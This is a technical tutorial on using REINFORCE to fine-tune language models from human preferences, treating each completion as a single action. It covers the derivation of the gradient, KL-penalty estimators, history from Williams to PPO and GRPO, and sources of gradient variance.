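# REINFORCE for language models with the whole completion as one action

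## Fine-tuning a language model from preferences, and the origin of REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, a type of reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a randomised decision rule (a policy) to make high-reward decisions more probable. Williams (1992) described it for small neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now use it to fine-tune large language models on human preferences. The algorithm samples an output, obtains a reward for it, and changes the output's probability in proportion to that reward. With a language model, the output can be the entire answer to a prompt, with one reward for all of it. Unlike Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual method for this fine-tuning, REINFORCE then needs no second network to predict rewards partway through the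 answer.

### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From a prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Generation draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. It stops when the draw is a special end-of-sequence token, or at a length limit. The completion $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is everything generated for the prompt, end-of-sequence token included, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way:

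$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and the distribution $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" probability 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the end-of-sequence token 0.9. The completion has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its log-probability is the sum of the three tokens' log-probabilities, about −0.22 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.02.

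### From comparisons to an objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic pipeline with three steps: training a model that can follow users' requests, training a reward model on human preference data, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step. People write good completions for a set of prompts, and training adjusts $\theta$ to lower $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ on them, which makes the human text more probable one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of this method: good demonstrations are expensive, questions of politeness or tone rarely have a single correct answer, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

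So the next step collects choices. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the human prefers that answer. The reward model turns many such choices into a function $r(x, y)$ that gives any completion a single number. Its builders typically take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer and put a layer with one output in its place. They then fit it on the assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

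$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred completion and $y_l$ the other. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the collected pairs. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every completion leaves the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a learned reward is meaningless. This is a problem for REINFORCE, which multiplies its updates by the reward, and is one reason to subtract a baseline from the reward first.

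The last step is the reinforcement learning. Its naive goal would be the highest average reward, but the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of completions, and a policy under strong optimisation drifts towards text on which the approximation is wrong. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that optimising without any restraint makes the model's text less coherent. The standard restraint is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The objective is then

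$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big], \qquad R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the average is over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and completions $y$ sampled from the policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own completions, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and hence the name. With $\beta = 0.1$, a completion that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$ from its reward. One that has become rarer gains a little.

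The reward in $J$ need not come from people. Lambert treats preference tuning as one stage of current post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Tokens as actions, or the whole completion as one

Reinforcement learning describes a problem by its states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. A language model fits that description in two ways.

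| | Token-level form | Whole-completion form |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The entire completion |
| Decisions per prompt | $T$ | 1 |
| After an action | The token joins the prefix, which is the next state | The episode ends |
| Output of the reward model | 0 until the last token, then $r(x, y)$ | $r(x, y)$ |

The whole-completion form is a contextual bandit, the textbook name for a problem with one observation, one choice and one reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) write out the token-level form in full in *ReMax*, which makes it easy to see why the whole-completion form can also be used. In a general decision problem, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each new state. For a language model, the new state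 is always the old prefix plus the chosen token, so every environment factor equals 1 and the product reduces to $\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the probability of the completion. The token-level rewards add up to $r(x, y)$, since all but one of them are zero. The two forms therefore have the same expected reward for every $\theta$, and so the same gradient.

Li and colleagues contrast preference tuning with the strategy game StarCraft II, where the next state is partly random and rewards arrive throughout. Treating a whole game as one action would fail, because a player who fixed every move in advance couldn't respond to new information. A language model writing an ordinary answer receives no such information between tokens. If it can query a search engine partway through, though, it receives text that the policy did not generate, and the prompt is no longer the only state that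 matters.

If rewards came at several points in a completion, one could still add them up and treat the total as the reward for one big action, but that would discard the information about when each one arrived. With a single reward at the end, no such information is lost. The KL penalty complicates this a little, because its log-ratio splits into one term per token, and PPO implementations apply each term at its own token. Ahmadian and colleagues regard these intermediate amounts as not meaningful and prefer to apply the whole penalty to the whole completion.

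They also argue that modelling partial completions is unnecessary for preference tuning. This stronger claim needs experiments, because the equality of the objectives doesn't establish it. Two formulations can have the same gradient and still lead to different ways of estimating it, some less noisy than others.

### Williams's rule and what he proved

Williams considered networks of units that produce their outputs at random. Unit $i$ draws an output $y_i$ from a distribution $g_i$ that depends on its input and its weights $w_{ij}$. The environment then returns a single number $r$, which goes to every unit, and each weight changes by

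$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(r - b_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \ln g_i}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The name REINFORCE abbreviates the formula REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility. The nonnegative factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is a learning rate. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline $b_{ij}$, which later writers call the advantage. The characteristic eligibility, now usually called the score, is the derivative of the log-probability of the output the unit sampled. It gives the direction to move a weight to make that output more likely. Williams required that the baseline not depend on the sampled output once the weights and the unit's input are fixed.

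Under that condition he proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. If all the learning rates equal one constant $\alpha$, the result is sharper:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W \mid W] = \alpha\, \nabla_W\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid W]$$

So $(r - b_{ij})\,\partial \ln g_i / \partial w_{ij}$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Any single estimate may be far from the true gradient, but the errors average to zero. The algorithm needs no derivative of the reward and no model of how the reward is produced.

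Williams's theorem concerns the average update, and individual updates can go the wrong way. One of his own cases is a single unit that outputs $y = 1$ with probability $p$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. With no baseline and a learning rate of $\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is a small constant, his rule becomes $\Delta p = \rho\, r\,(y - p)$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose $p = 0.25$, and the output 1 earns a reward of 3 and the output 0 a reward of 2. The unit outputs 1 a quarter of the time, which raises $p$ by $2.25\rho$, and outputs 0 three quarters of the time, which lowers $p$ by $0.5\rho$. The average change is $+0.19\rho$, towards the better output and consistent with the theorem, even though most individual updates lower $p$.

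The theorem also doesn't guarantee where learning ends up, and Williams said he had no general convergence result. When rewards are limited to 0 and 1, this same unit is known to eventually settle on one output for good, possibly the worse one.

The part of the paper closest to language models is a short section on episodes. A network now runs for $k$ time steps, and it may contain loops, so that earlier outputs feed into later ones. One reward arrives at the end. The update multiplies that reward, less the baseline, by a sum of eligibilities:

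$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(r - b_{ij}) \sum_{t=1}^{k} e_{ij}(t)$$

where $e_{ij}(t)$ is the characteristic eligibility at step $t$. To prove that the same guarantee holds, Williams unrolled the network in time. He made one copy of it per step, all with the same weights, applied the earlier result to each copy, and added up the contributions with the chain rule. The baseline must now be independent of every output in the episode.

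With tokens as the outputs and $T$ in place of $k$, this is the update for a language model with one reward per completion. The per-step eligibilities sum to the derivative of $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which equals $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Treating the whole completion as one action and applying Williams's single-step rule gives the same formula, so for plain REINFORCE the two forms differ only in how they describe the update. The choice between them matters when the baseline varies from token to token, as it does with a value network (a second trained model that predicts the final reward from a prefix). Williams also reported that the episodic version learned especially slowly in early simulations.

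Papers sometimes cite the wrong source for REINFORCE. The first version of *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, October 2024) cited McGovern and Sutton's *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (1998), which studies temporally extended actions in gridworld and simulated robot tasks and is not where the algorithm originated. The revision cites Williams instead.

### Translation, summaries and captions

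The method took more than two decades to become common in text generation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook, started this line of work in response to two problems with ordinary training. A model trained only to continue human-written text doesn't learn to continue from its own mistakes, so errors accumulate at test time. Training also rewarded one correct word at a time, while researchers judged whole outputs by metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences an output shares with a human reference. These metrics have no useful derivative, but REINFORCE doesn't need one, so the metric could serve directly as the reward.

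Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy, because 10,000 words and 20 positions allow $10^{80}$ possible strings, almost all of them worthless. Their remedy, MIXER, began with ordinary supervised training, which cut the effective number of choices at each step from 10,000 words to about 50. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sequence, and extended that stretch backwards in stages until it covered the whole sequence. Without beam search (a decoding method that tracks several candidate outputs at once and takes more computation), MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on summarisation from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2.

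Summaries from the model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU of only 5.8, below the 8.2 of the model trained without reinforcement learning. Training had improved the policy's ROUGE score but lowered its score on BLEU, a closely related metric. The KL penalty is meant to limit this kind of damage.

Image captioning researchers adopted the idea most readily. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), Rennie and colleagues used REINFORCE and took as the baseline the reward of the caption that the current model produces when it always picks its most probable word. This baseline requires unusually little computation. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) describes the method as popular from its release, and found that a different baseline performed better with no extra computation. The approach is still used with newer models. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented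 Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) follows supervised training with REINFORCE and uses the mean reward of the sampled captions as its baseline.

Other researchers added components instead. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a 2017 method by Bahdanau and colleagues as a successor to MIXER. This method trains a critic, also called a value network, alongside the policy.

The whole-completion form also came from machine translation. In 2017, Kreutzer and colleagues worked on translation systems that learn from weak feedback on their own output. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, writes that this line of research, called bandit structured prediction, treated a full translated sentence as a single action. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between it and preference tuning today. Ahmadian and colleagues credit the same 2017 work when they reduce preference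 tuning to a bandit problem.

### PPO, and the return to REINFORCE

Preference tuning of large language models first became popular with PPO, a token-level method with a value network and clipped updates. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation in 2020, other influential projects followed, and in 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues called it the canonical choice. Its popularity owed much to its record in games and robotics, where policies start out random and large updates can ruin them. From 2023 several groups asked whether a pretrained language model needs the same protection. Li and colleagues dropped the value network, which they said roughly doubles memory use, and returned to REINFORCE. As a baseline they used the reward of the completion produced by choosing the most probable token at each step, as Rennie and colleagues had done for captions seven years earlier. In 2024 Ahmadian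 and colleagues used REINFORCE with the whole completion as one action and a baseline computed from other completions of the same prompt. Cai has since written these two methods and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as versions of one estimator that use the same token scores but treat the reward differently.

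## The gradient for a whole completion, step by step

Gradient ascent on the expected reward $J(\theta)$ requires its derivative with respect to every parameter. $J$ is an average over all the completions the policy could generate, and there are too many to list. REINFORCE rewrites the gradient as an average over the policy's own completions, which we can estimate from a handful of samples.

### From expected reward to a gradient

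Take one prompt $x$ and leave out the KL penalty for the moment, so that each completion has a fixed reward $r(x, y)$. Expected reward is then a sum over completions, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

A finite vocabulary and a length limit make this sum finite, though enormous, so one can differentiate it term by term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

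Changing $\theta$ changes how often the policy answers "Paris", but not the reward for answering "Paris". The reward is therefore a constant coefficient in each term, which is why REINFORCE works with rewards that have no useful derivative, such as BLEU or a human rating.

Sampling can't yet estimate this sum, because the weights $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ are not probabilities. Some are negative, and over all completions they add up to zero. The remedy, which Lambert calls the log-derivative trick, starts from the derivative of a logarithm:

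$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the sum puts a probability back in front of every term, which makes the sum an average again:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

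The gradient is the expectation of reward times score. To estimate it, we sample completions from the policy, multiply each one's score by its reward, and average the products. The estimate is unbiased even with a single completion. If we also sample the prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, the same average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the full objective.

On average, the division by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ inside the score gives rare completions no extra weight beyond what the gradient of $J$ already gives them. A completion with probability 0.001 turns up only about once in a thousand samples, and dividing by 0.001 exactly makes up for its rarity. Cai points out that, for a given positive advantage, the division does make a single update larger for improbable choices, and regards this as the key driver of exploration.

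One more fact about the score does a lot of work below. Its average under the policy is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This is why Williams could subtract a baseline $b$ without changing the average gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that $b$ may even be random or depend on other completions, as long as it is independent of $y$ given the prompt. A later section discusses how to choose a baseline.

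### A two-token example

Suppose every completion has two tokens, each A or B. The policy has two parameters, the logits $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and token $t$ is A with probability $\sigma(\theta_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both logits start at 0, so each token is A with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise, regardless of the second token.

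The score of an A is the derivative of $\log \sigma(\theta_t)$, which is $1 - \sigma(\theta_t) = 1/2$. The score of a B is $-\sigma(\theta_t) = -1/2$. Each pair in the table gives the components for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in that order.

| Completion | Probability | Reward | Score | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| AB | 1/4 | 1 | (1/2, −1/2) | (1/2, −1/2) |
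| BA | 1/4 | 0 | (−1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| BB | 1/4 | 0 | (−1/2, −1/2) | (0, 0) |

Averaging the last column gives a gradient of 1/4 for the first logit and 0 for the second. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the expected reward is $\sigma(\theta_1)$, which has derivative 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 at zero and does not depend on $\theta_2$. No single sample gives (1/4, 0), though. Half the samples give a gradient of zero, and the other half move the irrelevant second logit by as much as the first.

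### Why the two forms give the same update

Write $p_t$ for $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ of the completion. Since the log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, its score is the sum of the token scores:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

In the example, the two token scores were in separate components because each token had its own logit. A real language model uses the same parameters for all tokens, so their scores add up in the same components.

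Multiplying by the advantage gives the whole-completion update for one sample:

$$\big(r(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

A token-level algorithm can also produce the right-hand side. It multiplies each token's score by the total reward from that token onwards, minus a baseline. When the only reward comes at the end, that total is $r(x, y)$ at every position. With the same baseline, the two forms therefore give the same gradient estimate for every sample, so they have the same noise.

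This relies on not discounting the reward. Much of reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive less than 1% of the final reward. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations of preference tuning set $\gamma$ to 1, since the reward is for the whole answer and there is no principled reason to give its opening words less credit.

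The formula for the gradient still holds when a model calls a search engine halfway through a completion. The probability of the full text then includes factors for the text that the search engine returned. Those factors don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero and they drop out of the score. Programs implement this with a mask that removes prompt tokens and tool outputs from the sum of token scores.

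### Where the two forms differ

The agreement ends once an algorithm treats tokens in ways that one number per completion cannot express.

A token-level baseline can vary with the prefix. Token $t$'s score averages to zero for any fixed prefix, so subtracting $b(x, y_{<t})$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a single $b$ does. It does change the individual estimates, because each token now has its own advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues reserve the name "Vanilla Policy Gradient" for this version, with a learned baseline for each prefix, and use "REINFORCE" for the version with one advantage per completion. Other writers use the two names interchangeably, which makes papers hard to compare.

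Bootstrapping goes further by replacing the actual reward with a value network's prediction at a later prefix. This can reduce noise, but if the prediction is wrong, the average gradient is wrong too. The whole-completion form has no later prefix at which to make a prediction.

Importance ratios correct for sampling completions from a policy other than the current one. There can be one ratio for the whole completion or one for each token, and Han and Hu show that these two choices estimate gradients of different objectives. When the samples come from the current policy, all the ratios equal 1 and the two choices are equivalent.

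That leaves the KL penalty, which splits naturally into one term per token and so can enter the update in several places.

### Differentiating the KL penalty

Unlike $r$, the penalised reward $R(x, y)$ contains $\theta$, because the KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. The argument that the reward is a constant coefficient no longer applies, and the product rule gives two terms:

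$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta R(x, y)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of $R$ is $-\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a multiple of the score. The second sum is the average of that, and the average score is zero. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

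So one can compute the penalised reward and treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. Keeping the extra term would not change the average gradient, because it changes each sample's multiplier from $R$ to $R - \beta$, which is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of $\beta$.

Now split the penalty by token. If the reference model gives token $t$ probability $q_t$, that token's log-ratio is $\ell_t = \log (p_t / q_t)$. The whole-completion form multiplies every token's score by the total $\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_T$, including log-ratios that the text had already incurred before the token appeared. A token can't affect what came before it, and the mathematics agrees. For $s < t$, the prefix up to $t$ already fixes $\ell_s$, and over the possible choices of token $t$ the score averages to zero:

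$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\big] = 0 \qquad \text{for } s < t$$

These products add noise and no bias. One can delete them and use

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

as the estimate of the KL gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this the cumulative estimate and note that it removes almost half the terms. For a completion of 200 tokens, 19,900 of the 40,000 products go. A token-level algorithm that charges each $\ell_t$ at its own token, and counts only rewards still to come, makes the same deletion automatically.

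The two-token example shows the effect of the deleted terms. Let the reference model be the starting policy, with every probability at 1/2, and suppose training has raised the first token's probability of A to 0.9 while leaving the second token unchanged. Then $\ell_2$ is always 0, and $\ell_1$ is $\log 1.8 = 0.59$ for an A and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for a B. The second logit is still at its reference value, so the correct KL gradient for it is zero. The whole-completion estimate still multiplies that logit's score of ±1/2 by $\ell_1$, which gives ±0.29 when the first token is A and ±0.80 when it is B. These values average to zero, whereas the cumulative estimate is zero for every completion.

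The log-ratios after token $t$ have to stay because the token affects which continuation follows, and the policy may be close to the reference on that continuation or far from it. A method that keeps only $\ell_t$ for token $t$ accounts for the token's own divergence but ignores its effect on the divergence of later tokens.

How much the extra noise matters depends on the task. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them on the smaller model's own text. The cumulative estimate and the whole-completion estimate with a leave-one-out baseline both reduced the divergence faster than the whole-completion estimate without a baseline. The KL term was the entire objective in that task, but in preference tuning it is weighted by a small $\beta$ and combined with a reward that also multiplies every token's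 score, so the gain from deleting terms is probably smaller.

### Putting the penalty in the loss

GRPO and many programs modelled on it leave the reward alone. They estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens and add $\beta$ times the estimate to the loss, where automatic differentiation acts on it. This looks equivalent, but in general it isn't. For any estimate $k(y)$ of the divergence, the product rule gives

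$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Automatic differentiation of $k$ produces only the first term on the right, because it treats the sampled text as fixed and omits the effect of $\theta$ on which texts appear. Putting $k$ in the reward as a constant produces only the second term. An estimate with exactly the right average can therefore still give the wrong gradient, whether it is differentiated directly or placed in the reward.

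Three estimates of the divergence are in common use, and John Schulman discusses all of them in an informal note. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}} / \pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are the log-ratio itself, $k_1 = -\log w$, along with $k_2 = \frac{1}{2}(\log w)^2$ and $k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$. Practitioners often prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. The next table applies the three estimates to the first token of the example, where A has probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference. The true divergence is 0.368, and its true gradient for the first logit is 0.198.

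| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient, in the loss | Average gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so a positive entry moves the policy back towards the reference and a negative one moves it further away.

Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise without penalizing divergence on average, because its derivative is the token's score, which averages to zero. Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\ell_t$ times the token's score, which is the correct gradient for that token even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of the divergence with its two arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This still pulls the policy towards the reference, but with a different strength,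 here about twice as strong.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, which is the opposite of what a penalty should do. The probability of token B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and its $k_3$ penalty is 2.39, against 0.14 for A. This larger penalty makes the policy produce B even less often. The $k_1$ penalty avoids this because it is negative for a token that has become rarer than it was under the reference, so it raises that token's reward. Adding $k_3$ to both the loss and the reward gives both terms of the product rule, and the two entries in its row sum to 0.198.

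Tang and Munos found code that differentiates KL estimates in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They tested the effects on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. With $k_1$ in the loss, the divergence from the reference grew over time as the policy drifted at random. With $k_3$ in the loss and a reward to maximise, the policy settled on the optimum of the swapped objective instead of the intended one. But when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was learning mathematics, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference, where the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. In the imitation task, where the models started far apart, $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

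In a larger comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with five completions per prompt and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made training unstable at several values of $\beta$. Putting $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, as one would expect of a penalty that can push the wrong way. The other two arrangements were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university science questions outside the training domain. For Llama it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

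These results favour putting the plain log-ratio in the reward, as REINFORCE already does. The size of the benefit is less certain. Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap between the two stable arrangements from their measurements of divergence and entropy. Accuracy also rose as $\beta$ fell, and in a separate experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, training with no penalty did best. Both groups used rewards that check an answer against a known solution, and neither tested a learned reward model. A learned reward model gives the policy more to exploit, so the penalty matters more, and an error in the penalty's gradient could do more harm.

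Work from 2026 repairs $k_3$ for people who want to keep it in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version that reports the value of $k_3$ but passes back the gradient of $k_2$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gets the same result by multiplying $k_3$ by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of itself. The factor equals 1, so the value is unchanged, but its derivative is the token's score, and this restores the missing half of the product rule:

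$$k_3\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + (1 - w)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Both repairs correct the gradient of each token's own divergence at a given prefix. Summing these gradients over a completion still leaves out each token's effect on the later log-ratios, so the sum isn't the full gradient of the objective. No repair is needed if the log-ratio is included in the reward for the whole completion.

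### The algorithm

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one or more completions for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Obtain the reward $r(x, y)$ for each completion.
4. Compute each completion's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and subtract $\beta$ times the difference from the reward.
5. Subtract a baseline to get the advantage, and treat the result as a constant.
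6. Multiply each completion's log-probability by its advantage, average over the batch, and change the sign to get a loss.
7. Take one gradient step on the loss.
8. Discard the completions and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In pseudocode:

```
for each batch of prompts x:
    y = sample(policy, x)
    logp = sum of log policy(y_t | x, y_<t) over completion tokens

    without tracking gradients:
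        logp_ref = sum of log reference(y_t | x, y_<t)
        R = reward(x, y) - beta * (logp - logp_ref)
        A = R - baseline

    loss = -mean(A * logp)
    take one gradient step on loss
    discard y
```

In step 3, a reward model gives unpredictable rewards to completions that hit the length limit and are cut off mid-sentence. Lambert recommends applying the reward model only to completions that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

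The loss is a surrogate, a formula used only for its gradient. Differentiating $-A \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with $A$ held constant gives minus the advantage times the score, so gradient descent on the loss moves the parameters along the estimated gradient of $J$. The average reward is a better measure of progress than the loss, unlike in supervised learning, because the loss can rise or fall while the policy improves.

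The code has to hold $A$ constant, even though the derivative of the penalty vanished in the derivation. The surrogate multiplies $A$ by $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so letting the gradient flow through $A$ would add $-\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ times the score. With a constant baseline, this extra term averages to $\beta$ times the gradient of the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. The program would run without an error but train a more random policy than the objective calls for.

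Many implementations also divide each completion's log-probability by its length. This division is not part of the derivation, and it changes what the algorithm optimises, as a later section explains.

Steps 7 and 8 take a single gradient step and then discard the completions because the expectation in the gradient formula is over completions from the current policy. After one step the policy has changed, so the old completions are samples from a different distribution. PPO needs importance ratios and clipping because it reuses each batch for several steps. Lambert notes that with one step per batch the ratio is always 1, clipping has no effect, and PPO's policy update becomes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

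## Why the gradient estimate is noisy

The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average, but in the two-token example no single sample equaled the true gradient. The size of the typical error determines how many completions an update needs, and sometimes whether training fails. The error size depends on the rewards, the length of the completion, and the probabilities the policy assigned to the tokens it sampled.

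### The variance of one sample

Leave out the KL penalty again. Write $A = r(x, y) - b$ for the advantage and $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the completion's score, so that one sample's estimate is the vector $A\,S$. Its variance is its average squared distance from the true gradient. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|A\,S - \nabla_\theta J\big\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[A^2\, \|S\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

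The baseline does not change the last term, so it can reduce the variance only by reducing the mean of the product of the squared advantage and the squared score norm. Averaging the estimates from $N$ independent completions divides the variance by $N$.

If the squared advantage and the squared score norm are uncorrelated, the mean of their product splits into factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^2\, \|S\|^2\big] = \Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(r)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[r] - b)^2}_{\text{offset}}\Big)\; \mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2$$

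The spread measures how much rewards differ between completions of the same prompt, and the offset measures how far their average is from the baseline. Completion length affects the noise through the score norm. For a real model the split is only approximate. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar product as an exact identity, with the variance of $r - b$ in place of the bracket. That can't be right in general, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance, so the identity would imply that an offset adds no noise.

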